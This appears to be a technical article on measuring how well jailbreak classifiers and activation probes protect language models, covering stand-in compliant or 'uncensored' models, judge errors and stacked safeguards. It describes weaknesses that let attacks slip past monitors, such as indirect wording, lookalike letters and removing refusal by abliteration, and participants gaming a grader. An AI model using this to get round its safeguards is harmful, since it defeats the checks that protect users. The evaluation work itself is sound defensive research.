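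The attack success rate against Pixtral-12B was 2% behind the classifier that reads images, and 59% and 61% behind the two that don't. The 95% confidence interval is 0.6% to 7% for the 2% rate and 49% to 68% for the 59% rate. These intervals don't overlap, so the test clearly distinguishes the two classifiers.

Pixtral isn't fully compliant, however. Even without a classifier, 40 of the 100 image requests failed to get a harmful answer. WildGuard blocked nothing, so its run shows how Pixtral responds on its own. In that run, Pixtral gave 59 harmful answers, refused 35 requests and gave 6 responses that were neither refusals nor harmful. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang, Guan and colleagues report 14 unaided refusals in 100, which doesn't match these counts.

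The Pixtral tests can also be used to check the correction, because the researchers report both attack success rates and actual blocks. In the table, the uncorrected estimate is 1 − s and the corrected estimate is 1 − s ÷ u.

| Classifier and input | Without classifier (u) | With classifier (s) | Uncorrected estimate | Corrected estimate | Actual detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, plain text | 45% | 9% | 91% | 80% | 81% |
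| GuardReasoner-VL, images | 60% | 2% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| WildGuard, images | 60% | 59% | 41% | 2% | 0% |
| WildGuard, disguise 1 | 60% | 44% | 56% | 27% | 28% |
| WildGuard, disguise 2 | 51% | 31% | 69% | 39% | 30% |

The uncorrected estimate of WildGuard's detection rate for requests in images is 41%, although WildGuard never received any of those requests. The corrected estimate is within 2 points of the true rate in every row except the last, where it is 9 points too high. WildGuard may have caught a larger share of the attacks that Pixtral would have answered than of the rest, but Pixtral would have answered only 51, so chance could also explain the gap.

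The correction can't fix a test on a model that refuses most attacks. Llama Guard blocked 81 of 100 plain-text requests in front of InternVL3-8B, but the attack success rate was 5% with or without it, so the corrected estimate of its detection rate would be zero.

### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only version of the production model is usually the best stand-in, because it has much the same knowledge and writing ability. The developer can also use its answers as a benchmark for grading attacks, as Anthropic did in a programme that paid outside participants to break its classifiers. An attack succeeded on a question if the response scored at least half the helpful-only model's average. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions by that standard. Nine succeeded on more than six, but none succeeded on more than five when the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only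 model gave.

Sharma and colleagues found that even these models sometimes refuse or go off topic, and filtered out such responses before training their classifiers.

The main obstacle is getting access to a helpful-only model. Anyone who obtained such a version of a leading model could get the help that the safeguards exist to prevent, so developers have good reason to keep it in-house. Outside testers normally need the developer's permission and must follow its security rules. A company that sells a guardrail for other companies' models may never get access.

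### Weakly aligned open models

An outside tester can instead download a model whose refusal training is weak. In tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Mistral-7B refused 38% of plain harmful requests, compared with 92% to 95% for three other open models of similar size. That makes it much better suited to this purpose, but even without a classifier, at most 62% of the requests could have produced harmful answers, unless some responses both refused and gave harmful information.

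A tester who chooses a less fully trained version of a model won't necessarily get one that complies more. Tülu 3, an open model, has published versions from three successive stages of its training after pretraining. The first-stage version refused the most, rejecting 100% of harmful requests and 45% of harmless ones. The final version refused 96% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones.

Small or old models also write worse answers, which can distort a test of an output classifier. Sharma and colleagues found that their output classifiers did better on attacks built with unfamiliar techniques than on familiar ones. They suggest that some of the unfamiliar attacks may have damaged the model's ability to write a sensible answer, which made its answers look more suspicious to the classifier. Another possible explanation they give is that the techniques were new to the input classifier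 but not necessarily to the output classifier.

If the hypothesis is right, an output classifier will look better behind a weak stand-in than behind a capable production model. A weak stand-in could also make the classifier look worse, because vague answers contain less harmful detail for it to recognise. A tester can check for either effect by grading the answers for competence and comparing the classifier's detection rates on competent and poor answers.

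### Open models with refusal training removed

Some people modify open models so that they stop refusing requests. They may train the model further on examples of compliance, or edit its weights to suppress the internal patterns that lead to a refusal. Anyone can download these modified models, often labelled "uncensored", and a tester can choose one that is newer and more capable than the weakly aligned models.

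The modification can damage other abilities, and how much depends on the model and method, so the tester should give the original and modified versions the same ordinary questions and compare the answers. If the original developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, the modified model may also stop refusing but still lack the knowledge to answer correctly. Its answers would then be fluent but wrong, and a non-expert judge might accept them.

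Someone also has to check what the model wrote, as the *BELLS-O* researchers did for a sample of their uncensored model's responses.

### How a tricked model's answers differ

All three kinds of stand-in can differ from a jailbroken production model. A jailbroken model sometimes refuses and then gives harmful information, as InternVL3 and Pixtral did under disguise 1. When the requests were in plain images, only one of Pixtral's responses did this.

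A model that never refuses won't write such mixtures, so testing with it can't reveal the refusal-cue shortcut that Feng and colleagues found in WildGuard and other classifiers. A classifier with that weakness could score well on the stand-in's responses and then miss harmful responses from the production model. The tester can check for this by adding saved responses from successful attacks on the production model, or by inserting refusal sentences into the stand-in's answers, as Feng and colleagues did.

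Jailbreaks also affect the form of an answer. In some, the attacker asks for the answer in program code, a cipher or another language, and Sharma and colleagues had to convert such answers into plain English before grading them. A stand-in that receives only plain requests will write plain answers, which may be easier to classify, so it should receive the same jailbreak prompts as the production model, even though it would answer without them.

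A classifier that reads activations works only with the model it was built for, so it can't be tested with a stand-in for the production model.

### Handling the harmful answers

A successful run leaves the tester with a collection of harmful text. How dangerous that text is depends partly on the model, since a leading developer's helpful-only version can help more with a weapon than Mistral-7B can. A developer probably already has secure storage for the text, while someone who downloads an open model has to arrange it.

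The choice of questions can reduce the risk. For its bug-bounty programme, Anthropic chose ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects that it considered safe to share with participants. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, selecting them partly for their ethical judgement.

Another precaution is to publish verdicts instead of responses. Zhang, Guan and colleagues include the prompts and the judges' verdicts on every response in the paper's supplementary files, and provide the harmful responses only to researchers who ask for them. Others can recompute every figure from the verdicts, but would need the responses to check whether the judges were right.

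### Anthropic's helpful-only comparison

The earlier comparison by Sharma and colleagues used a random 10% of the bug-bounty prompts and included a helpful-only model. The attack success rate was about 16% for that model and 14% for the safety-trained one. Adding an input classifier to the safety-trained model lowered its rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%.

None of the four systems combines the classifiers with the helpful-only model, so this doesn't test the classifiers in front of a model that complies. Adding that combination still wouldn't have established their detection rate, because many of the reworded prompts no longer asked for anything harmful. Only 16% of attacks succeed against the undefended model, so the attack success rate with the classifiers can only narrow their detection rate to a range 84 percentage points wide.

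A valid test therefore needs suitable prompts as well as a compliant model. Sharma and colleagues screened the prompts for their automated test with a helpful-only model. This screening brings the stand-in's baseline compliance rate close to 100%, although the rate may be slightly lower in a repeat run because responses vary.

The gap between 16% and 14% would probably be much larger on ordinary harmful requests, which no one has adapted to the model. The participants wrote their prompts to defeat a system that included a safety-trained model, so the sample over-represents prompts that such a model would answer. The small gap therefore doesn't show that refusal training is nearly useless.

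The classifiers in this comparison also blocked a lot of harmless material. Sharma and colleagues had set them to favour security over convenience, and the system refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on the same service and an even lower attack success rate on the sampled prompts. But participants had not written their attacks against that version, so its measured attack success rate may be too low.

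### The benign arm

A classifier that blocks everything would score 0% in front of a compliant model, so interpreting GuardReasoner-VL's 2% also requires knowing how often it blocks harmless requests. Zhang, Guan and colleagues measure how well it distinguishes harmful images from harmless ones by subtracting the share of harmless images it blocked from the share of harmful images it blocked. The difference is 88 percentage points for ordinary harmless requests and only 18 for difficult ones.

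Testers can also mistake the model's own refusals for the classifier's blocks on harmless prompts. On 100 plain harmless requests, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B refused 1, Llama-3.1-8B refused 10, Qwen2.5-7B refused 11 and Tülu-3-8B refused 16. If a tester counted every refusal from a pipeline containing Tülu as a block, a classifier that never blocked anything would appear to have a false positive rate of 16%. Using a compliant model removes most of this error, and subtracting the number of refusals in a run without the classifier removes the rest, on average.

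Sharma and colleagues made that subtraction for their chemical-weapons classifiers, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. The increase was larger on harmless chemistry questions, so a benign arm should include prompts from the subject that the classifier guards.

If the attacks use a disguise, the harmless prompts should use it too. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmful requests written with lookalike Cyrillic letters, but it also refused 99% of harmless requests written the same way, so the high refusal rate doesn't show that it recognized harm. To test the cause, Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept the sentence that announces an encoding but left the request in ordinary letters. That sentence alone raised refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%.

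These results are for target models, but a classifier could respond to a disguise the same way. A benign arm with only plain prompts wouldn't reveal whether it does. The researchers checked 11 papers on disguised attacks and two benchmarks of excessive refusal, and found only one that reported how often disguised harmless requests were refused or flagged as unsafe.

Counting blocks may not be enough for an agent, because a guardrail could allow a safe instruction at the start and still interrupt the agent before it finishes. The benchmark for embodied agents also compares how often the agent completes its tasks with and without the guardrail.

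### Errors by the judge

A judge that treats any answer as harmful is especially a problem when testing with a compliant model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found this error when they ran an automated judge on responses to plain harmless requests. It reported a successful attack for 61% to 70% of them, depending on the model, although there was no attack. On harmful requests, the success rate it reported was within one percentage point of the share of requests the model didn't refuse. Because the judge was detecting whether the model had answered, the researchers reported no attack success rates.

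A judge that mislabels useless or harmless answers as harmful makes few errors when the model refuses nearly everything, because it has few answers to label. A compliant model answers everything, and some of its answers are useless or harmless. Suppose it gives 60 harmful answers and 40 useless ones, and an output classifier blocks 54 of the harmful answers and nothing else. The classifier's detection rate is 90%. With a judge that labels every answer harmful, the measured attack success rate would be 100% without the classifier and 46% with it, so the apparent detection rate would be only 54%.

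With an input classifier, the same judge would give the correct detection rate, because it counts every prompt that gets through as a successful attack. But it would also accept a stand-in model whose answers were worthless, so the tester would overestimate how much harm the classifier prevented.

The tester can check the harm judge by running it on the benign arm's answers. The prompts there are harmless, so almost any positive verdict is an error. Without that check, a high undefended baseline is hard to interpret. In the Pixtral image test with WildGuard, the judge labelled 58 of the 64 responses without a refusal as harmful. Those verdicts may all be right, since the requests were openly harmful, but a judge that labelled every answer harmful would have produced a similar count. The comparison between the classifiers doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy, because GuardReasoner-VL blocked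 98 images and the other two blocked none.

Counting refusals instead of harmful answers introduces a different error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues instructed their refusal judge to count a response that only repeated the request as a refusal. When they gave the judge 1,500 encoded requests as responses, it labelled every one a refusal. Two independent annotators estimated that 63% and 49% of the responses it labelled refusals on encoded prompts were repetition or irrelevant text. A tester who sees many refusals from a stand-in model should therefore check whether the model understood the prompts.

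Judges also differ in strictness. Zhang, Guan and colleagues had four judges score the same responses to requests disguised as code. The defence under test reduced attack success by all four judges' scores, but the absolute rates differed by a factor of two to four. Much of the difference came from answers that had the structure of a harmful program but lacked the harmful part. An undefended success rate of 60% under one judge might be 30% under another, but the ratio of defended to undefended success is more stable, provided that the judge is equally strict in both runs.

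Attackers can also exploit a judge. In Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, some of the most successful participants got the model to write very long answers, which earned points for mentioning expected topics even when they gave little practical help. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mainly found weaknesses in the grading, not in the classifiers.

Random errors matter most when few harmful answers remain. In a repeat test of one commercial model, all 100 responses were identical to the first run, but the judge's verdict changed on 3 of them for one disguise and 7 for another. Changes of that size could double a 2% attack success rate or reduce it to zero. With so few harmful answers, a person can read all of them and a sample of the responses that the judge labeled harmless.

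## Classifiers that read the target model's own activations

When a tester replaces the target model with a compliant one, a text classifier still receives the same prompts. A linear probe's input changes, because the probe reads the target model's activations and a different model produces different activations from the same prompt.

### What a linear probe computes

To build a probe, a developer chooses a layer of the target model and records its activations for a set of labelled prompts. Each prompt becomes a list of numbers. The lists had between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers in the four models that Tsatsos (2026) studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Training finds a weight w for each number x, and a constant b, that give harmful prompts high scores and harmless prompts low ones:

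score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Suppose a probe reads only two activations, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. A prompt that produces activations of 3 and 1 scores 4, which the logistic function converts to a 98% probability of harm. If another model produces 1 and 2 from the same prompt, the score is −1 and the probability is 27%.

Some changes in the activations don't affect the score. For example, if the first activation rises by 1 and the second by 2, their effects on the score cancel out.

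### Why a compliant model no longer isolates the classifier

Suppose a probe detects 90% of harmful prompts on the production model and 60% on a compliant version of it. The probe's weights may not fit the compliant version's activations, or the probe may have relied on signs that the production model was about to refuse, which the compliant version lacks. We can't tell which explanation is right from swapping the models, and the 60% isn't the probe's detection rate in production.

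If a probe reads prompts, the tester can avoid the swap by running the production model on labelled prompts, recording the probe's scores and ignoring the model's replies. This gives a true detection rate. But if the probe has learned to recognise an upcoming refusal, it will mostly flag prompts that the model would have refused anyway. The detection rate then reflects the model's refusal training, even though the tester has counted only the probe's blocks.

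A probe that reads responses also needs harmful text, which can come from a model other than the one being probed. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) used a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 to write training data for probes on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. A tester could give such text to the production model, but the model's activations might differ from those it produces when a jailbreak makes it write the answer itself.

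### Anthropic's low-cost monitors

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. They trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for help with biological weapons.

One probe scores every token and keeps a running average in which the newest score counts for half. The prompt's final score is the highest average reached. After a run of zeros, one token scoring 0.9 raises the average to 0.45, and three in a row raise it to 0.79. A short harmful passage can therefore trigger the probe even in a long prompt. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier.

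The running-average probe performed slightly better than a separate classifier 2% of the target model's size, and worse than one 9% of its size. The researchers give 0.1% as an illustrative figure for how much of the target model's computation the probe uses, because the real figure depends on confidential details.

The target model's refusals don't inflate these results, because the test used labelled prompts. But the attacks weren't aimed at the probes. About 2,500 of the harmful prompts came from people attacking Claude 3.5 models, while the probes read Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. Another 4,000 or so were fixed questions rewritten in various ways. The researchers warn that probes could do worse than separate classifiers against people who attack them directly.

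### Combining a probe with a text classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., January 2026) describes a system in which a probe selects about 5.5% of traffic for a text classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, to read. The system decides whether to block those exchanges using a weighted sum of the two scores, 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the text classifier's. Because an exchange that exceeds the probe's threshold gets another check instead of a refusal, the developer can set the threshold low without blocking many harmless exchanges. The table compares this system with three earlier ones and gives costs relative to the oldest.

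| System | Computing cost | Refusal rate on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe followed by text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The system clearly uses much less compute. Over a month of live traffic, its refusal rate was slightly higher than those of the two previous systems.

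The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, they would be expected to find about four, but would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models.

A better test of what the probe contributes used about 7,000 saved exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. Combining a probe with a text classifier gave a lower attack success rate than combining two text classifiers, and the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the text classifier's. All the combinations scored the same exchanges, so differences in the target model's refusals can't explain the result. The probe seems to detect attacks that the text classifier misses, but the target model might already refuse them.

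### Comparing a probe with the model's refusals

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, test whether probes catch more harmful prompts than the model refuses. To match the false positive rates, they set each probe's threshold so that the probe flags as many harmless prompts as the model refuses, then count the harmful prompts the probe flags.

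Suppose a model refuses 5 of 100 harmless prompts and 30 of 100 harmful ones. Two hypothetical probes, each set to flag 5 harmless prompts, might give these results:

| | Model's refusals | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged, out of 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful prompts flagged, out of 30 the model refused | 30 | 28 | 18 |
| Harmful prompts flagged, out of 70 the model answered | 0 | 13 | 7 |
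| All harmful prompts flagged, out of 100 | 30 | 41 | 25 |

Probe A misses 2 prompts that the model refused but catches 13 that it answered, for a gain of 11. Probe B misses 12 and catches 7, for a loss of 5.

Probe B could still be useful in a pipeline, because the model would refuse the 12 prompts the probe misses. The probe would stop another 7, but it would also block up to 5 more harmless prompts. The matched comparison shows which is the better detector on its own, while the 7 out of 70 is closer to an incremental detection rate.

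### Results for 15 models

Mishra and colleagues tested 38 ways of reading activations on 15 open models of up to 32 billion parameters from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the research institute AI2. The test set had 1,712 harmful prompts reworded to sound more innocent and 536 harmless prompts reworded to sound more suspicious.

These classifiers read the activations either at the end of the user's request or just before the reply. A few fixed tokens that mark the start of the model's turn separate the two points. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that activations at the end of the request mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those just before the reply mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. They therefore designed a monitor, Latent Guard, to read the end of the request. It compares a prompt's activations there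 with the average activations for known harmful and harmless prompts.

The table gives medians across the 15 models, so the difference column doesn't exactly match the column before it. The last column counts only models with a statistically clear difference.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught | Difference from refusals, in points | Models where better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusals | 32% | – | – |
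| Latent Guard, end of request | 23% | −10 | 0 / 13 |
| Latent Guard, just before reply | 44% | +7 | 12 / 0 |
| Linear probe, 200 examples, just before reply | 40% | +8 | 8 / 2 |
| Linear probe, 4,000 examples, end of request | 32% | −2 | 1 / 1 |
| Linear probe, 4,000 examples, just before reply | 30% | −3 | 1 / 7 |
| Llama Guard 3, which reads text | 40% | +7 | 9 / 2 |

The version of Latent Guard that reads activations just before the reply flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the models refused, but only 18% of those they answered. The gain over the model's own refusals was largest on Gemma-3-27B, at 16 percentage points, and the classifier flagged 27% of the prompts that model answered. On Llama-3-8B, which refused the most, it flagged 12% of answered prompts and slightly fewer harmful prompts overall than the model refused.

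To find out where the gains came from, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that depends only on the prompt can't match both decisions. Latent Guard's scores tended to follow each model's decision when read just before the reply, but hardly did when read at the end of the request. All the methods that clearly beat the refusals were closely tied to the model's decision. They seem to work as an early, more sensitive measure of refusal, which can also flag prompts that the model came close to refusing.

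The 18% doesn't measure harm prevented, because the researchers counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as an answer. When another language model checked 135 such replies to harmful prompts, it found harmful help in only 13. Most of the others were partial answers, harmless versions or refusals in different words. That check didn't focus on prompts that Latent Guard flagged, but the researchers read the openings of 12 replies to flagged prompts and found three or four that complied fully.

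### Exceptions and limits

The outcome depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. When Mishra and colleagues set it using only harmless requests with alarming words, the linear probes trained on 4,000 examples caught about 47 to 50 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model's refusals did. But at that threshold, the probes also flagged most harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, so the gain wouldn't carry over to mixed traffic.

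The type of attack also matters. The models refused only 5% of harmful requests framed with persuasive arguments. Most of the activation-based methods caught more, up to 26% when they read the end of the request.

Jev, a commercial model that reads only the text, did better on these prompts, catching 67% of all the harmful ones and 52% of those the models answered. Its developer hasn't published its size or training data, so this isn't a direct comparison with a probe that uses little compute.

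The study covers simple probes that read prompts. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also follows the response, so it can react to harmful content after the model has failed to refuse. The study's negative result therefore doesn't show whether that probe adds protection.

### Indirectly worded requests

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) also finds that probes are weakest on the prompts where they are most needed. Karne prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests and sent them to Gemma-4-31B-IT. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. A request counted as answered if a judge found that at least one of eight replies complied, which is a better measure than searching for refusal phrases.

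The table shows the share of indirect requests that each classifier caught when set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

| Classifier | What it reads | Requests the model refused | Requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe, which learns which tokens matter most | Activations | 71% | 22% |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% |
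| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% |

WildGuard and the probes caught similar shares of the refused requests, but WildGuard caught more than twice as many of the answered ones. Karne's explanation is that the model and the classifiers both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so softer wording gets past them.

Combining classifiers helped little. Of 21 pairs limited to the same 1% false positive rate, only one did better than the best single classifier. Anthropic's probe and text classifier worked well together, perhaps because both were trained specifically on weapons-related attacks. Karne's probes, by contrast, were trained on 3,000 general prompts.

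### Transfer between versions of one model

Swapping a refusal-trained model for a compliant version of it may still be a useful test if the probe works equally well on both. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but Latent Guard's scores at the end of those requests hardly changed. The researchers report a similar result for the activations associated with refusal, so even a probe that relies on those might still work after this kind of training.

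In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested small models from four families, including "abliterated" versions with weights edited to remove refusal. Moving a probe from the instruction-tuned version to the abliterated one lowered AUC by at most 0.003. But abliteration does change the activations. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) reports that abliteration substantially reduced the distance between activations for harmful and harmless prompts in three standard models.

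Transfer from a base model, which has had no refusal training, is less reliable. Tsatsos moved probes from four base models to their instruction-tuned and reasoning versions and found that AUC fell by at most 0.015. Llorente-Saguer also found little loss in three model families, but on Gemma-3 AUC fell by 0.057. At a 1% false positive rate, the transferred probe detected 17.5% of harmful prompts, while a probe trained on the instruction-tuned model detected 75.1%.

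AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, so it can stay the same even if every score shifts and the old threshold no longer works. None of these experiments used a developer's helpful-only version of a production model. A developer who has one can send both versions the same labelled prompts and compare which ones the probe blocks at the production threshold. If they differ much, the result on the helpful-only version isn't a reliable guide to the probe's performance in production.

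## From the classifier's own rate to the safety of the whole system

The strongest objection to measuring a classifier separately is that users and attackers deal only with the whole pipeline. If a pipeline gives harmful answers to 1% of attacks, the danger is the same whether the classifier or the target model stopped the other 99%. Testing the whole pipeline also captures any interaction between the two, which separate tests can miss.

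The objection is right for an operator who runs one fixed model with one fixed classifier and wants to know whether the service is safe enough. That operator should test the whole pipeline and rely on the result. The classifier's own rate could mislead them, because a classifier that detects 95% of attacks adds nothing if the model would have refused the same 95%.

The combined figure does not support conclusions about a different pipeline, or about what would happen if either the classifier or the model stopped working.

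### When the combined figure isn't enough

Fine-tuning can change the target model while the classifier stays the same, as when Zhao and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests. The combined figure measured before fine-tuning then no longer applies, but an input classifier's detection rate still does.

A new model raises the same problem, especially if the developer changes the classifiers too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes improvements to GPT-5.6's classifiers, followed by further work on the model's own safeguards for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested both models with their safeguards on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's pipeline refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

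SecureBio's test counts blocks and model refusals together, so it can't show which of them increased. OpenAI also tested the models without classifiers, and the safety score on the most severe biology prompts rose from 0.943 to 0.998. Better refusals probably explain part of the gain, but OpenAI's prompts were different from SecureBio's, and the classifiers may also have become stricter.

Comparing guardrail products requires separate rates because of the floor effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave safe responses to at least 99.5% of known jailbreaks in each of four categories. If a tester used those prompts to compare two guardrail products in front of that model, the attack success rates could differ by at most about half a percentage point.

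Developers often also claim that each layer still protects users when the other fails. The combined figure can't support this claim, because a pipeline that stops 99% of attacks might consist of a model that refuses 99% and a classifier that detects none.

### Why the two rates can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying the classifier's miss rate by the undefended model's attack success rate gives the pipeline's attack success rate only if the two components fail independently. Otherwise, the true rate may be higher or lower.

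Multiplying the two components' failure rates underestimates how often the whole system fails when the same wording gets past both. In Karne's test of indirectly worded requests, Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 340 of 647, or 53%, and the linear probe missed about 57% of all 647. Multiplying these rates gives 30%. But the probe missed 79% of the requests that the model answered, so about 42% would have got past both. WildGuard's failures overlapped less with the model's, so the product was closer to the actual rate, at 24% compared with 28%.

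The classifier's rate measured alone can also make the whole system look less safe than it is. When the classifier is tested in front of a compliant model, an attacker only has to get past the classifier. In the deployed system, the same prompt must also get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse, and a change that helps the prompt get past one may make it fail against the other. For example, an attacker might use lookalike Cyrillic letters to hide a request from a text classifier, but Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmful requests written that way.

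If most tricks that fool the classifier also make the model refuse, few attacks will succeed against the pipeline, even if attackers can easily defeat each component separately. The classifier's rate, measured alone, would then make the pipeline look weaker than it is.

### A study of seven safeguards

Common security advice is to stack safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this in August 2026 by attacking seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, first separately and then together. They used 100 harmful requests and repeated each attack three times.

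They argue that the diversity of two safeguards can mean three different things, each with its own test:

- **Shared vulnerability:** whether an attacker can get the same requests past both safeguards, using a different prompt for each.
- **Shared failure:** whether both safeguards fail on the same prompt.
- **Remaining risk:** how often an attacker succeeds when the safeguards work together.

A prompt must read smoothly to get past a filter for improbable text, but smooth writing doesn't help it get past a classifier that judges meaning. Two safeguards could therefore be vulnerable on the same requests but never fail on the same prompt.

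The table shows the success rates of two attacks against each safeguard used alone. One attack evolves prompts by recombining ready-made sentences. The other uses a language model to read the target's replies and rewrite the prompt.

| Safeguard | Evolved prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
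| Filter for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model (a guardrail classifier) | 3% | 19% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against evolved prompts. The majority vote helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference.

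The guard model did much worse against rewritten prompts, although that attack tried a median of only 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the other attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that about 81% of the rewriting attempts still failed against the guard. But 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so crediting the guard with the 81% would repeat the attribution confound. The attack succeeded 22% of the time without the guard and about 19% with it, a difference that may be due to chance. That difference also doesn't measure how the guard does on a fixed set of prompts, because the attack adapted to the guard.

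### How much the safeguards' failures overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated a correlation for each of the 21 pairs of safeguards, using the evolved prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean that attacks on the two safeguards succeeded for exactly the same requests. The 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

However, two runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62. Only five of the 15 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, by at most 0.026, and the no-safeguard correlation varied from 0.56 to 0.66. Most of the correlation between safeguards seems to arise because Vicuna answers some harmful requests more readily than others. Adjusting for this reduced the pairs' average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171.

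Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less, but the guard blocked nearly everything, which left few failures to compare. The low correlations therefore don't mean that the guard is especially good at covering the other safeguards' weaknesses.

The researchers also ran every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. The guard blocked 786. The filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked anything, so every result was Vicuna's own answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the unprotected model on the shared prompts as well, to detect safeguards that aren't doing anything.

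When they repeated this test with Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts. Yet the results with and without the probe correlated at 0.965, because nearly all the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway. The filter for unusual tokens blocked only 295 prompts, but the results with and without it correlated at 0.520, because it stopped attacks that would have succeeded. Counting only blocks would have made the probe seem more useful.

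### What happened when the safeguards worked together

With all seven safeguards, 2% of the evolved attacks on Vicuna succeeded, about the same as with the guard model alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also tested the other six safeguards without the guard model.

Multiplying the six separate attack success rates gives 14%, but the actual rate was 57%. Each of the six rates is already lowered by the 26% of attacks that fail without any safeguard, so the product counts those failures six times. Counting them once gives about 64%, much closer to the actual rate.

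Alotaibi and Ahmed made their own estimate of 47% from the share of requests that succeeded against each of the six safeguards separately. They conclude that estimates from separate tests make a stack look safer than it is.

Randomness in the attack probably explains much of the gap. Without a safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, it would succeed in both of two runs on only about 67%. Requiring success in two runs therefore lowers the estimate by 7 points even without safeguards. For the four pairs of safeguards the researchers tested together, the gaps were 7 to 9 points.

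Alotaibi and Ahmed also argue that a stack could be safer than separate tests suggest, because a single prompt has to get past every safeguard. But in their tests, wherever the difference was large enough to measure, the stack was less safe than they had estimated.

The evidence for interaction is stronger on harmless prompts, which the researchers didn't change between runs. At least one of the seven safeguards, tested alone, led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts. All seven together led to refusals on 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse. Some safeguards change what the model reads or how the system chooses its answer, so combining them can have effects that none has alone. The full stack refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts.

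These results support part of the original objection, because nobody could have predicted 83 refusals from the separate tests. The exact rates may not apply to current commercial systems, since the study used two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and did not include attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

### A test with four combinations

A tester can measure the classifier, the model and their overlap by sending the same attacks to a refusing model and a compliant one, each with and without the classifier. The table shows the number of harmful answers to 1,000 attacks in an invented example.

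| Target model | Without classifier | With classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1,000 | 250 |
| Refusing | 200 | 80 |

Testing the classifier with the compliant model gives the classifier's own detection rate. Adding the classifier reduces harmful answers from 1,000 to 250, so it detects 75% of attacks.

The classifier's **added benefit** is measured with the refusing model. The classifier reduces harmful answers from 200 to 80, preventing 120. This lowers the harmful-answer rate by 12 percentage points and gives an incremental detection rate of 60%.

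**The overlap** is the difference between the two reductions. The classifier prevents 750 harmful answers from the compliant model but only 120 from the refusing one. Either component would stop the other 630 attacks by itself.

The four results are enough to sort all 1,000 attacks:

| | Classifier catches | Classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing model refuses | 630 | 170 | 800 |
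| Refusing model answers | 120 | 80 | 200 |
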